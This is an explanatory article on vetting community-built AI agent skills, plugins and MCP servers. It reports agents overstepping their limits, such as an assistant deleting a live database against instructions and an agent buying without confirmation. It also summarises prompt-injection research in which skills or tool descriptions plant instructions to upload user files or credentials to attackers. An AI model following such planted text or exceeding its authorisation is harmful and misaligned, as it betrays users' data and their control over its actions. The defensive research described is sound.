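# Trust in AI agents: vetting community-built agents and skills before deployment

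## Agents, skills and the marketplaces that distribute them

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model not only writes replies but also opens files, runs commands, sends messages and operates other programs on someone's behalf. Much of what an agent can do comes from additions that strangers publish on public websites, where anyone can install them with a single command. Vetting means assessing such an addition, or a complete agent, before installing or using it. People have vetted ordinary software for decades, but a large part of an agent addition is plain prose, which the agent reads and follows.

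### The parts of an agent

An agent is a model together with the instructions, tools, data and permissions that let it act. The model is the trained AI system that processes text and determines what to write or do next. By itself, it can only produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the user then has to carry out the steps the model suggests, by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

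Tools relieve the user of that work. A tool is an operation, such as reading a file or running a command, that the surrounding program carries out when the model outputs a request for it. The program then adds the result to the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The model then selects the next step.

Instructions from the company that built the product, from the user, and from files in the folder where the agent is working all reach the model through the same context window. Permissions determine which folders the agent can open, whether it can reach the internet, and which commands it can run without asking. The surrounding program or the operating system enforces them regardless of what the model decides. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, explains that a written rule never to edit a certain file "is a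 request, not a guarantee", whereas a script that blocks the edit is enforcement.

Claude Code comes with tools for handling files, searching, running code and using the web. Users add other capabilities through extensions, meaning any third-party additions to an agent. The simplest kind of extension is the skill.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires the folder to contain only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a few lines of metadata and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The metadata must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The folder may also hold scripts (small programs that the agent can run), reference documents, and assets such as templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent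 Skills* (2025), written by the engineers who designed the format, compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, illustrate the format with a skill that summarises CSV files, which are plain-text tables with commas between the columns. A harmless skill of that sort could have this layout:

```
csv-summary/
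├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── summarise.py
└── references/
    └── date-formats.md
```

Its SKILL.md could be as short as this:

```
---
name: csv-summary
description: Summarises CSV files. Use when the user
  asks what a table of data contains.
---
1. Run scripts/summarise.py on the file.
2. If the dates look ambiguous, read
   references/date-formats.md.
3. Report the rows, the columns and any missing values.
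```

The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the program around the model copies the name and description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions, which takes roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The numbered steps and the script stay on the disk. If the user then asks what is in a file named sales.csv, the model compares the request with the descriptions, finds that csv-summary fits, and opens SKILL.md. The three steps are now in the context window alongside the user's own words. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens for this part. The model uses scripts and reference documents last. It runs summarise.py when it follows step 1, and opens date-formats.md only if it has trouble with the dates.

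In Claude's products, the model can run a skill's script without reading it, which matters a good deal for vetting. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the script's code never enters the context window when the model runs it. The model receives only what the script prints, such as "1,204 rows, 6 columns, 17 missing values". Anthropic presents this as more efficient, and it is, because the model doesn't have to write equivalent code each time. The built-in prompt for OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, similarly instructs the model to prefer running or patching a skill's scripts rather than retyping long blocks of code. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompt on his weblog.

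A script runs with the agent's own privileges, as Yang and colleagues point out, and those privileges vary by product. Skills that developers use through Anthropic's programming interface run in an isolated container with no network access. In Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine, skills have the same network access as any other program there. So the same csv-summary folder could send the sales figures anywhere from Claude Code, but not from the isolated container. The example skill that Yang and colleagues print is malicious, and its last step tells the agent to upload the CSV file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

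The format does little to limit what a skill can do. An experimental field, allowed-tools, lists tools approved in advance, so it grants access more than it restricts it, and support for it differs between products. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample skill with a "permissions" field, but the published specification has no such field. The standard's validation tool checks only that the metadata is well formed and follows the naming rules, so a "valid" skill is not necessarily safe.

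### Plugins, MCP servers and custom agents

A skill supplies know-how, while an MCP server connects an agent to outside systems. The server is a program that offers the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common format for exchanges between AI applications and outside systems. According to the protocol's official overview, a server can also offer resources and prompts. If the sales table were in a company database instead of a file, an MCP server would handle the login and fetch the data, and a skill would still explain how to summarise it.

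A custom agent is closer to a role, such as "data analyst". Its publisher writes a full set of instructions and may choose skills for it to load in advance. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is the subagent, to which the main agent delegates a task. A user who uses a stranger's subagent definition adopts all of its instructions, and sees less of the work because the subagent runs in its own context window and returns only a summary.

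Hooks are commands that run automatically at a fixed event, such as after every file edit, without the model deciding to run them. A plugin bundles any mix of skills, subagents, hooks and MCP servers into one unit that the user installs in one step. Anthropic warns in its plugin guide that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." On its own, csv-summary does nothing until a request matches its description, but a plugin that includes it may also install a server that runs alongside every session and hooks that fire whether or not anyone mentions a CSV file.

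Software users have met similar arrangements before. Browser extensions add functions to a web browser, and npm packages are pieces of ready-made code that JavaScript programmers download from a public registry. Both let people run code by authors they have never met. Liu and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, rated these older kinds of extension alongside the newer ones:

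| | Browser extension | npm package | MCP server | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What its code may do | Runs in a sandbox | Full access | Full access | Full access |
| How closely anyone checks it | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| How much the system decides by itself | Nothing | Nothing | Varies | A great deal |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code runs without reaching real data or systems. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. "Full access" is accurate for a skill in Claude Code but not for one in Anthropic's closed container. "Minimal" checking describes the end of 2025. Yang and colleagues found that by November 2026 two of the larger marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh, scanned their skills, while SkillsMP and skills.rest still did not. A "moderate" rating also provides little assurance, since earlier research cited by Liu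 and colleagues had identified 4,410 Chrome extensions that stole search queries.

The autonomy ratings have held up best. An npm package runs when code that a programmer wrote calls it. With a skill, the model chooses when to load the instructions, how to interpret them and which scripts to run. Liu and colleagues argue that this gives people fewer chances to review the code before it runs.

### From one company's feature to a shared standard

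Anthropic launched skills on October 16, 2025, as a feature of Claude. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published thousands of them on GitHub and written loaders so that competing agents could use them. This was not hard, since any agent that can read a folder can in principle use a skill. OpenAI added support to ChatGPT and Codex that December and to its API in February 2026.

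On December 18, 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Willison read it the same day and called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Both descriptions are fair, and the standard's brevity probably explains both why it was adopted quickly and why it doesn't cover permissions. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block and that already managed the Model Context Protocol. The foundation took in three other projects that day, which brought its total to ten (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The first items on Anthropic's proposed roadmap for the standard are versioned releases, a formal procedure for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

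At the handover, Anthropic reported that more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard, and that people had published 1 million skills and installed skills nearly 280 million times. According to Jones in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, the last two figures come from skills.sh, a single directory run by the web company Vercel, and cover seven months. The directory bases its installation counts on anonymous reports from Vercel's installer, as skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, and users can switch these reports off. The reports count installations rather than people, and they miss every skill that someone copied by hand or fetched with another tool.

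The numbers are more useful as a sign of growth. Around February 2026, Vercel's *Skills Night* reported that the directory had 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. By October, skills had increased about fourteenfold and installations about 140-fold. Catalogues that count differently have different totals. SkillsMP listed 35,530 skills in December 2025. By November 2026 it indexed over four million skill files, according to Yang and colleagues.

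### Marketplaces that host and marketplaces that index

A marketplace is a site where people publish and find extensions or agents. Some marketplaces store the files and others only link to them, which determines who controls what a user receives.

ClawHub is the registry for skills used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger built to work through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a publisher uploads a bundle of files, and ClawHub creates a version record that nobody can change. The user's copy of OpenClaw installs the bundle from the registry and records its source so that updates come from the same place. ClawHub also hosts plugins on similar terms. Anyone may publish, subject to automated checks and moderation. Because the operator holds the same files that users will download, it can scan them, attach the result to a particular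 version and block the download. Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub for their study.

Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* describes skills.sh as "a directory and leaderboard for skill packages". The packages stay in their authors' GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's folder and its change history), so a user with a complaint has to take it to the author's repository. According to SkillsMP's *Agent Skills Marketplace*, a scraper builds the site's catalogue by regularly collecting skills from public repositories that have at least two stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", and picks up later changes at its next visit. The operator of such a directory can remove a listing but not the repository, and the author can rewrite a skill at any time after it is listed.

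Claude Code's plugin marketplaces are indexes, despite their name. Anthropic defines one as "a catalog, not a hosted store". It is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anyone can make one, and companies have begun to run internal collections. Jones mentions Block, whose engineers share hundreds of skills, and the marketing firm Brainlabs, where staff submit skills for human review before the skills reach colleagues' agents.

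Users can also install skills without a marketplace. In April 2026, GitHub added a command, gh skill, that installs a skill directly from a repository into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents (GitHub, 2026). No marketplace operator is involved, so whoever runs the command is responsible for vetting the skill.

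## Why a capable model does not make a trustworthy agent

Long before anyone built agents on language models, researchers who study trust distinguished being good at a task from being safe to rely on. Someone who installs a stranger's skill may miss this distinction and assume that the model will cope with whatever the skill contains. They might reason that a system that can write working software should notice that a skill for summarising tables has no reason to upload them.

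### Capability, reliability, trust and trustworthiness

Capability is what a system can do, and developers usually report it as the share of test tasks the system completes. Reliability is how steadily and safely the system performs once people depend on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four parts, taken from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool times out or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how little damage its failures do.

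Two agents with the same capability score can differ in consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues measure for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of repeated runs in which the agent completes the task. The value is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs over ten tasks. Agent A always completes nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. Agent B completes every task nine times out of ten, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Agent A's user can do the tenth task by hand, but agent B's user has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of new releases had improved accuracy much more than reliability.

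Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, summarise its components in the 1995 model as ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is acting in the trusting person's interests, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts.

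People can therefore trust an agent that doesn't deserve it, or refuse to trust one that does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "trust calibration" to mean matching trust in a delegate to the delegate's true capabilities. The paper defines trust as a degree of belief rather than a willingness. Its definition covers the delegate's skill and also whether the delegate respects explicit constraints and the delegator's unstated intent.

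Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations and restricted their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with volition. Whether a model qualifies is debatable, but assessing an agent doesn't require settling that. An agent's ability comes largely from the model. Its benevolence depends a good deal on people, because the publisher of a skill may have written the instructions to benefit the user or someone else. Its integrity mainly means staying within what the user authorised. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, treats output quality as ability and respect for the limits of authorisation as integrity. An agent that writes an excellent email and sends it without permission has ability but lacks integrity.

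Survey answers show a similar division. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) measured trust in AI with an established questionnaire. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged the two and kept competence separate. These ratings record impressions, though, and according to *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a sense of social presence and emotional engagement may also support trust. A user may therefore trust an agent for its friendly manner, which is no evidence that a script written by a stranger is safe.

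Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who always "shoots the messenger." The staff can predict this reaction perfectly but still won't risk delivering bad news. People may also cooperate with someone they distrust if an outside control removes the danger. Limiting an agent's permissions is this kind of control, because it reduces what the user could lose and so how much trust the user needs.

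### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on an agent because its model scores well has three premises:

1. An agent's conduct depends partly on text and code that the model's maker did not write.
2. Capability tests measure how well a system completes tasks, not what it does when part of its input is hostile.
3. A high capability score does not predict good conduct under hostile input.

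If all three premises are true, a high score alone is not a good reason to rely on an agent assembled from strangers' parts. The argument fails without the premise about prediction. Many driving tests include no icy roads, but if people with high marks also drove better on ice, a high mark would still be a good reason to ride with someone in icy conditions. Capability scores could be informative in the same way if capable models also tended to resist attacks.

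*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the software around a model changes what the agent does. The researchers built working imitations of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and gave eight agents 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to get the agent to do something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but a third party has planted instructions against the user's interest in an email, a tool's description or a skill. This is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows the planted text as an instruction instead of treating it as material to read. A program then checks the simulated service itself, for example to see whether PayPal sent the money. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the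 harmful action.

In one comparison, the researchers ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in two systems. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, 46.7% of indirect attacks and 58.8% of direct attacks succeeded. In OpenClaw, the rates were 35.6% and 38.6%. The agent completed a similar share of ordinary tasks in both, 80.5% in the Agents SDK and 78.5% in OpenClaw. Part of the gap in attack success may come from how the researchers chose their attacks. They kept attacks that had already worked on a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, so the attacks probably work better against agents built with that kit than against OpenClaw.

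One sentence in a skill can also change what an agent does. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and ran them in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. One instruction, added to a skill for making presentations, tells the agent to back up every edited file to "our central server", which belongs to the attacker. The researchers call such an instruction contextual because it would be legitimate in some companies. Without a security policy to consult, the agents carried out 41.0% to 79.0% of the contextual instructions, depending on the model.

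The model's maker still has much influence, because its training largely determines which requests the model refuses. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents the same malicious goals undisguised, almost all refused. But the people who write the agent's other parts determine how a request looks when it reaches the model.

Capability tests leave hostile input out by design, since the usual result is an average success rate on tasks that nobody is trying to sabotage. Even the broader reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues cover only natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude attacks. The finance tasks in Chen and colleagues' test show how much this can conceal:

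| Model and surrounding software | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 97.7% | 40.4% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.6% | 35.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 96.5% | 15.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 95.1% | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 94.9% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
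| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 92.8% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 92.4% | 54.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 12.8% | 33.6% | 37.8% |

Seven of the eight agents completed between 92% and 98% of the ordinary tasks, so a bank comparing them on that score would see little difference. Under indirect attack, the same seven range from 7.1% to 60.0%. The indirect attack results are more relevant for anyone vetting a skill, because they cover honest users whose agents read a stranger's text.

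### Three hypotheses about capability and attacks

Published results support each of three hypotheses about how a model's capability relates to its resistance to attack. A more capable model might resist better because it can recognise more tricks, or worse because it follows instructions more faithfully, including an attacker's. Capability and resistance might also be unrelated.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that capability is itself a source of danger, which they call the "Paradox of Capability". They planted instructions in the descriptions of tools on MCP servers. A weather tool's description, for instance, might require the agent to list the files on the user's desktop, supposedly to keep the data current. They ran 32 such cases five times on each of eight models and searched the sandbox afterwards for traces of the harmful action. Average attack success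 ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, to 99.7% for GPT-4o.

The figures support the paradox only weakly. GPT-4o did worst, but it was also the oldest model in the test. Claude 4 Sonnet, released about a year later, was at 89.7%. All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and nearly all failed so often that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Qwen3 32B's low average comes mostly from two of the six kinds of attack. It carried out only 15% of the attacks that called for hidden system commands, which Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute to its inability to follow complicated instructions.

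Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, compared larger and smaller models from the same developer and found a clearer pattern, in which attacks succeeded more often against the larger models. One agent in each team secretly tried to talk the others into one of 238 harmful actions. The attempts succeeded in 67.6% of cases when the team ran on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and in 81.7% when it ran on the 70-billion-parameter version. The rate was 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% for the stronger GPT-4.1.

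The hostile agent ran on the same model as its victims, so a larger model may have been a better manipulator. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed sentence telling the agents to ignore their previous instructions also worked more often on the larger Llama, at 64.1% against 52.0% on the smaller one. The exception is Qwen3, a model trained to reason step by step, which had the lowest rate in the main experiment, 40.1%. These models are also older.

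The newest evidence for the danger hypothesis is Sun and Zhang's *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026). They connected Codex to a simulated robot arm and gave it 36 tasks that could end in harm. Some came from a malicious user, some involved a planted instruction, and some were innocent requests in a dangerous setting. Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting. Runs ended in an unsafe outcome 72% of the time at low effort (26 of 36), 75% at medium effort, and 94% at high effort (33 of 35).

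GPT-6 Astra never refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the user wanted a prohibited slogan on a whiteboard. When a run ended without an unsafe outcome, it was because the agent tried to do the task and failed. With more reasoning, the agent became better at finishing tasks but no more cautious. The numbers are small, and planted instructions showed no trend, with 10, 9 and 10 successes out of 11 at the three reasoning levels. The lack of refusals is more striking, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' test consistently refused undisguised malicious goals. The two studies used different models and requests, but together they suggest that caution in office software may not carry over to a robot.

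The best support for the idea that more capable models are harder to hijack comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by planting text in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted better, with success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

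Newer model versions have also resisted attacks better than older ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In Chen and colleagues' test, OpenClaw completed 86.3% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.5 and 78.5% with GPT-5.2, while indirect attacks succeeded about half as often with the newer model (17.7% against 35.6%). But developers train newer models against known attacks as well as making them more capable, so comparing versions can't show which change helped.

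The relationship is much weaker across developers. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), and thirteen models are too few to distinguish a moderate benefit from none. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, while attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Chen and colleagues likewise found robustness "mostly uncorrelated" with performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 3 Pro in Google's kit completed 87.0% of those tasks and GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw completed 86.3%, but indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against the former and 17.7% against the latter.

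Even within one family, how models rank in resisting attacks can depend on where the attack is hidden. Schmotz and colleagues tested the same three Claude models on obviously harmful instructions inside skill files, such as orders to delete the whole file system or encrypt the user's documents for ransom. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 15.9% and Sonnet 4.5 46.3%. With 82 attacks per model, the gap between Haiku and Opus is six attacks and could be chance, but the gap between those two and Sonnet is far too large to be chance.

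A likely reason for the difference is that many defences train a model to distrust instructions that appear in data, such as an order in the middle of an email. A skill consists entirely of instructions, as Schmotz and colleagues point out, so finding an instruction in one is not a warning sign. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Attacks through skills succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 83.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% for attacks through the environment, such as emails and web pages. A model's good record against malicious emails is therefore weak evidence that it will resist malicious skills.

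The three sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because an attack has to clear two hurdles. The model must follow the planted instruction, and it must then manage to carry it out. The attack success rate is the product of the two rates:

attack success rate = share of instructions followed × share of those completed

Suppose a model attempts 80% of planted instructions and completes 40% of those it attempts, so 32% of attacks succeed. If a more capable model attempts just as many but completes 95% of them, 76% of attacks succeed. If its developer has also trained it to attempt only 5%, at most 5% of attacks succeed, however capable the model is.

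An agent can look safe because it is incompetent. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks across all domains, and its indirect attack success rate of 28.5% was lower than that of most of the stronger agents. Chen and colleagues explain that it complied with most attacks but often failed to finish them. The robot arm's failures at low reasoning effort probably belong in the same category. Dziemian and colleagues attribute differences in how often models follow planted instructions more to model family and training than to raw capability.

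Capability may help a model recognise an attack, but it certainly helps the model carry one out. A capability score doesn't show which effect is larger in a particular agent.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage without any malicious extensions or planted content. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known incidents. An AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The developers had judged both agents capable in internal assessments. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the agents had the ability but failed on integrity, because they went beyond what their users had authorised.

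In 17 of Sun and Zhang's robot tasks, the user has a legitimate goal and doesn't notice a danger in the surroundings. In one task, the agent has to wipe a power strip, and the cloth is visibly wet. In another, it has to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The requests would be harmless in most rooms, so the agent can detect the danger only by examining the scene. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 12 of the 17 tasks at low reasoning effort and in 16 at high effort.

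This limits what vetting an extension can achieve. For example, a skill written in good faith might tell an agent to clear out temporary files, and a user might keep unfinished work in the temporary folder. A reviewer could read every line of the skill and find nothing wrong. The harm would come from applying a reasonable instruction in circumstances that its writer never saw.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score because averages are a poor guide to rare accidents. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

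### Could better models catch bad skills themselves?

The weakness these figures describe may be temporary. Recent models resist attacks far better than their predecessors, and a good enough model might read a skill before using it and reject anything malicious. Schmotz and colleagues tested a version of this by asking models to review skills in advance. The models approved between 88% and 99% of the untouched skills and identified most of those the researchers had tampered with.

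A model's resistance to attacks can improve a great deal, but the improvement seems to come mostly from training aimed at attacks. Nothing in the evidence suggests that resistance improves automatically with higher scores on mathematics or programming. Anyone choosing a model to run community skills therefore has good reason to prefer one that has done well in attack tests, preferably tests that use the same surrounding software and hide the attacks in skills.

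A model may run a skill's scripts without reading them, in which case it can't object to harmful code in them. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, contextual attacks succeeded in 71.8% of cases when the harmful part was in a separate script and in 53.8% when it was in SKILL.md itself. For obvious attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many successful attacks, the model had not checked the script before running it.

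Agents can also recognise harm too late. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in OpenAI's and Google's kits carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. They suspect that the kits encourage the model to request several actions in one batch, which leaves it little chance to consider each one. Liu, Tang and colleagues observed agents, mainly ones running on DeepSeek and Claude models, that noticed the damage and tried to repair it. They regard this as a promising second line of defence. Repair could work for a deleted file that has a backup, but an agent can't take back a password it has already sent to a stranger.

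Malicious publishers can also rehearse their attacks. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners. A publisher can install the same agent, try many wordings and publish only one that works. The more relevant figure is then how often a successful attack works again, which Dziemian and colleagues found was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT families. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Competitors could see the whole conversation, which a publisher usually can't, so real attacks should be harder. Even so, the average rate understates the risk that a patient attacker poses to the best-defended models.

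Finally, some skills can't be judged from the file alone. Whether the presentation skill's backup instruction is theft or routine depends on who owns the server. When Schmotz and colleagues gave the reviewing models a policy that authorised the actions, most of the models still rejected the skills. Agents using the skills made the opposite mistake of carrying out prohibited actions. In a comparison of three models, the agents carried out 46.8% of the contextual instructions when they had no policy and 26.1% when a policy prohibited the action. With the prohibition in place, that figure rose to 43.7% when the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description.

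## Malicious, vulnerable and risky skills

Researchers need collections of correctly labelled skills to test scanners, but ambiguous cases such as the presentation skill's backup instruction are hard to label. Yang and colleagues found that existing collections applied different standards. Some skills labelled malicious were only careless, and others looked strange without enough evidence of an attack.

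### Intent and harm

To label skills consistently, Yang and colleagues ask whether someone designed each skill to compromise its user (intent) and whether its behaviour can cause damage, whatever the designer meant (harm).

| Intent | Behaviour can cause damage | No harmful behaviour found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

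A skill is malicious if its author intends harm, even if the attack fails, as when a skill tries to steal passwords but sends them to a mistyped address. A skill is suspicious when a reviewer can't determine the intent, for example because the skill contains unexplained scrambled text. A skill is labelled benign when its intent seems honest and the reviewer has found nothing harmful, but the label doesn't guarantee that the skill is safe.

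Other studies use the term vulnerable skills for non-malicious skills with flaws that could cause harm or let an attacker in. Most of these would count as risky in Yang and colleagues' scheme, but a risky skill need not have a flaw. Liu and colleagues separate tools that are "dangerous by design" from tools that are dangerous because of a defect. A skill for wiping old disks, for example, is dangerous by design because it has to erase data to be useful.

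Reviewers can often observe harm, but they have to infer intent, and they disagree about it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, had two people review the results, and confirmed 157 skills as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 and considered 95 malicious and 34 benign. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the marketplaces' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation, but a marketplace risks little by removing a skill that researchers have reported, so the removals are weak evidence of intent.

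### Four hard cases

A list of forbidden actions can't separate these categories, because honest skills perform most of the same actions. Security staff test their own systems for weak points with penetration-testing tools, which look for passwords and list sensitive files as a thief's tools would. Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in their sample. They reviewed 60 of the flagged skills by hand and found that 68.3% behaved like legitimate tools, while 31.7% had warning signs such as hidden uploads or misleading descriptions. A legitimate penetration-testing skill is therefore risky rather than malicious, but attackers can disguise a malicious skill as one.

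A credential manager has to read passwords to do its job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a credential as leaked when it reaches a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated function. By that standard, a skill can enter a password on the matching website without leaking it, but not if it also sends a copy elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe a legitimate use of a credential that a scanner blocked. The clawcall skill, which makes phone calls for its user, was sending its API key (a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service) to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key.

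The third case is a skill with unpinned dependencies, meaning that its scripts rely on packages other people maintain and the developer hasn't specified an exact version of each. The installer may then fetch the newest version, so an attacker who gains control of a package can send new code to people who install the skill. Liu and colleagues count this as a low-severity vulnerability, and it was the most common of the 14 problems they looked for in a sample of 1,218 skills. Yang and colleagues list warnings about unpinned packages among the reasons scanners wrongly block benign skills. Neither group considers unpinned dependencies malicious, but they disagree about whether the possibility of later harm makes a skill vulnerable now.

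The last step of the CSV skill uploads the user's file to an outside address "for validation". Yang and colleagues call this malicious because the stated reason is a pretext, and summarising a table doesn't require sending it anywhere. If the description had offered to check tables with a named validation service, the same upload would be the skill's stated purpose, though still risky for anyone with confidential data. If the reviewer couldn't find out who owned the address or why the file had to go there, "suspicious" would be the right label.

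### Hostile authors, takeovers and careless developers

Liu and colleagues trace the harm to three sources. Hostile authors publish skills to attack the people who install them. Attackers take over legitimate skills by gaining control of the author's account, the repository or a package the skill depends on. Well-meaning but careless developers write insecure code or request more access than their skills need.

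Takeovers are a familiar problem in older software. Research cited by Liu and colleagues found that compromising one maintainer could affect thousands of packages. An attacker who takes over a skill would need to change very little. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill that differed from the original by three added lines out of 487. The added lines were instructions for the agent to run a backup script, which silently uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. The attacker published a separate copy, but could have reached the original skill's existing users by adding the same lines in an update.

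Of the 520 skills that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found leaking credentials, 437 did so through negligence and 83 were malicious. The most common mistake was leaving in debugging code that prints a password or key, which caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the negligent skills. In an ordinary program, such code might only clutter a log, but in an agent, whatever a script prints goes into the model's context window, so someone who can chat with the agent may be able to get the password by asking for it.

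Another 107 skills had secrets written directly into their files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. This may put the developer at risk rather than the user, because a stranger can use the developer's account. About 72% of these cases showed signs that an AI tool had helped write the code.

What a reviewer should do also depends on the source of the harm. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the files after Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported their findings. Asking a hostile author for a fix makes no sense, and the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills. After a takeover, an earlier version of the skill may still be good.

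### Code in scripts and instructions in prose

Yang and colleagues describe two channels through which harmful behaviour can enter a skill. In the code channel, the attacker puts malicious code in one of the skill's scripts. In the instruction channel, the attacker writes a harmful instruction into the text the agent reads and follows.

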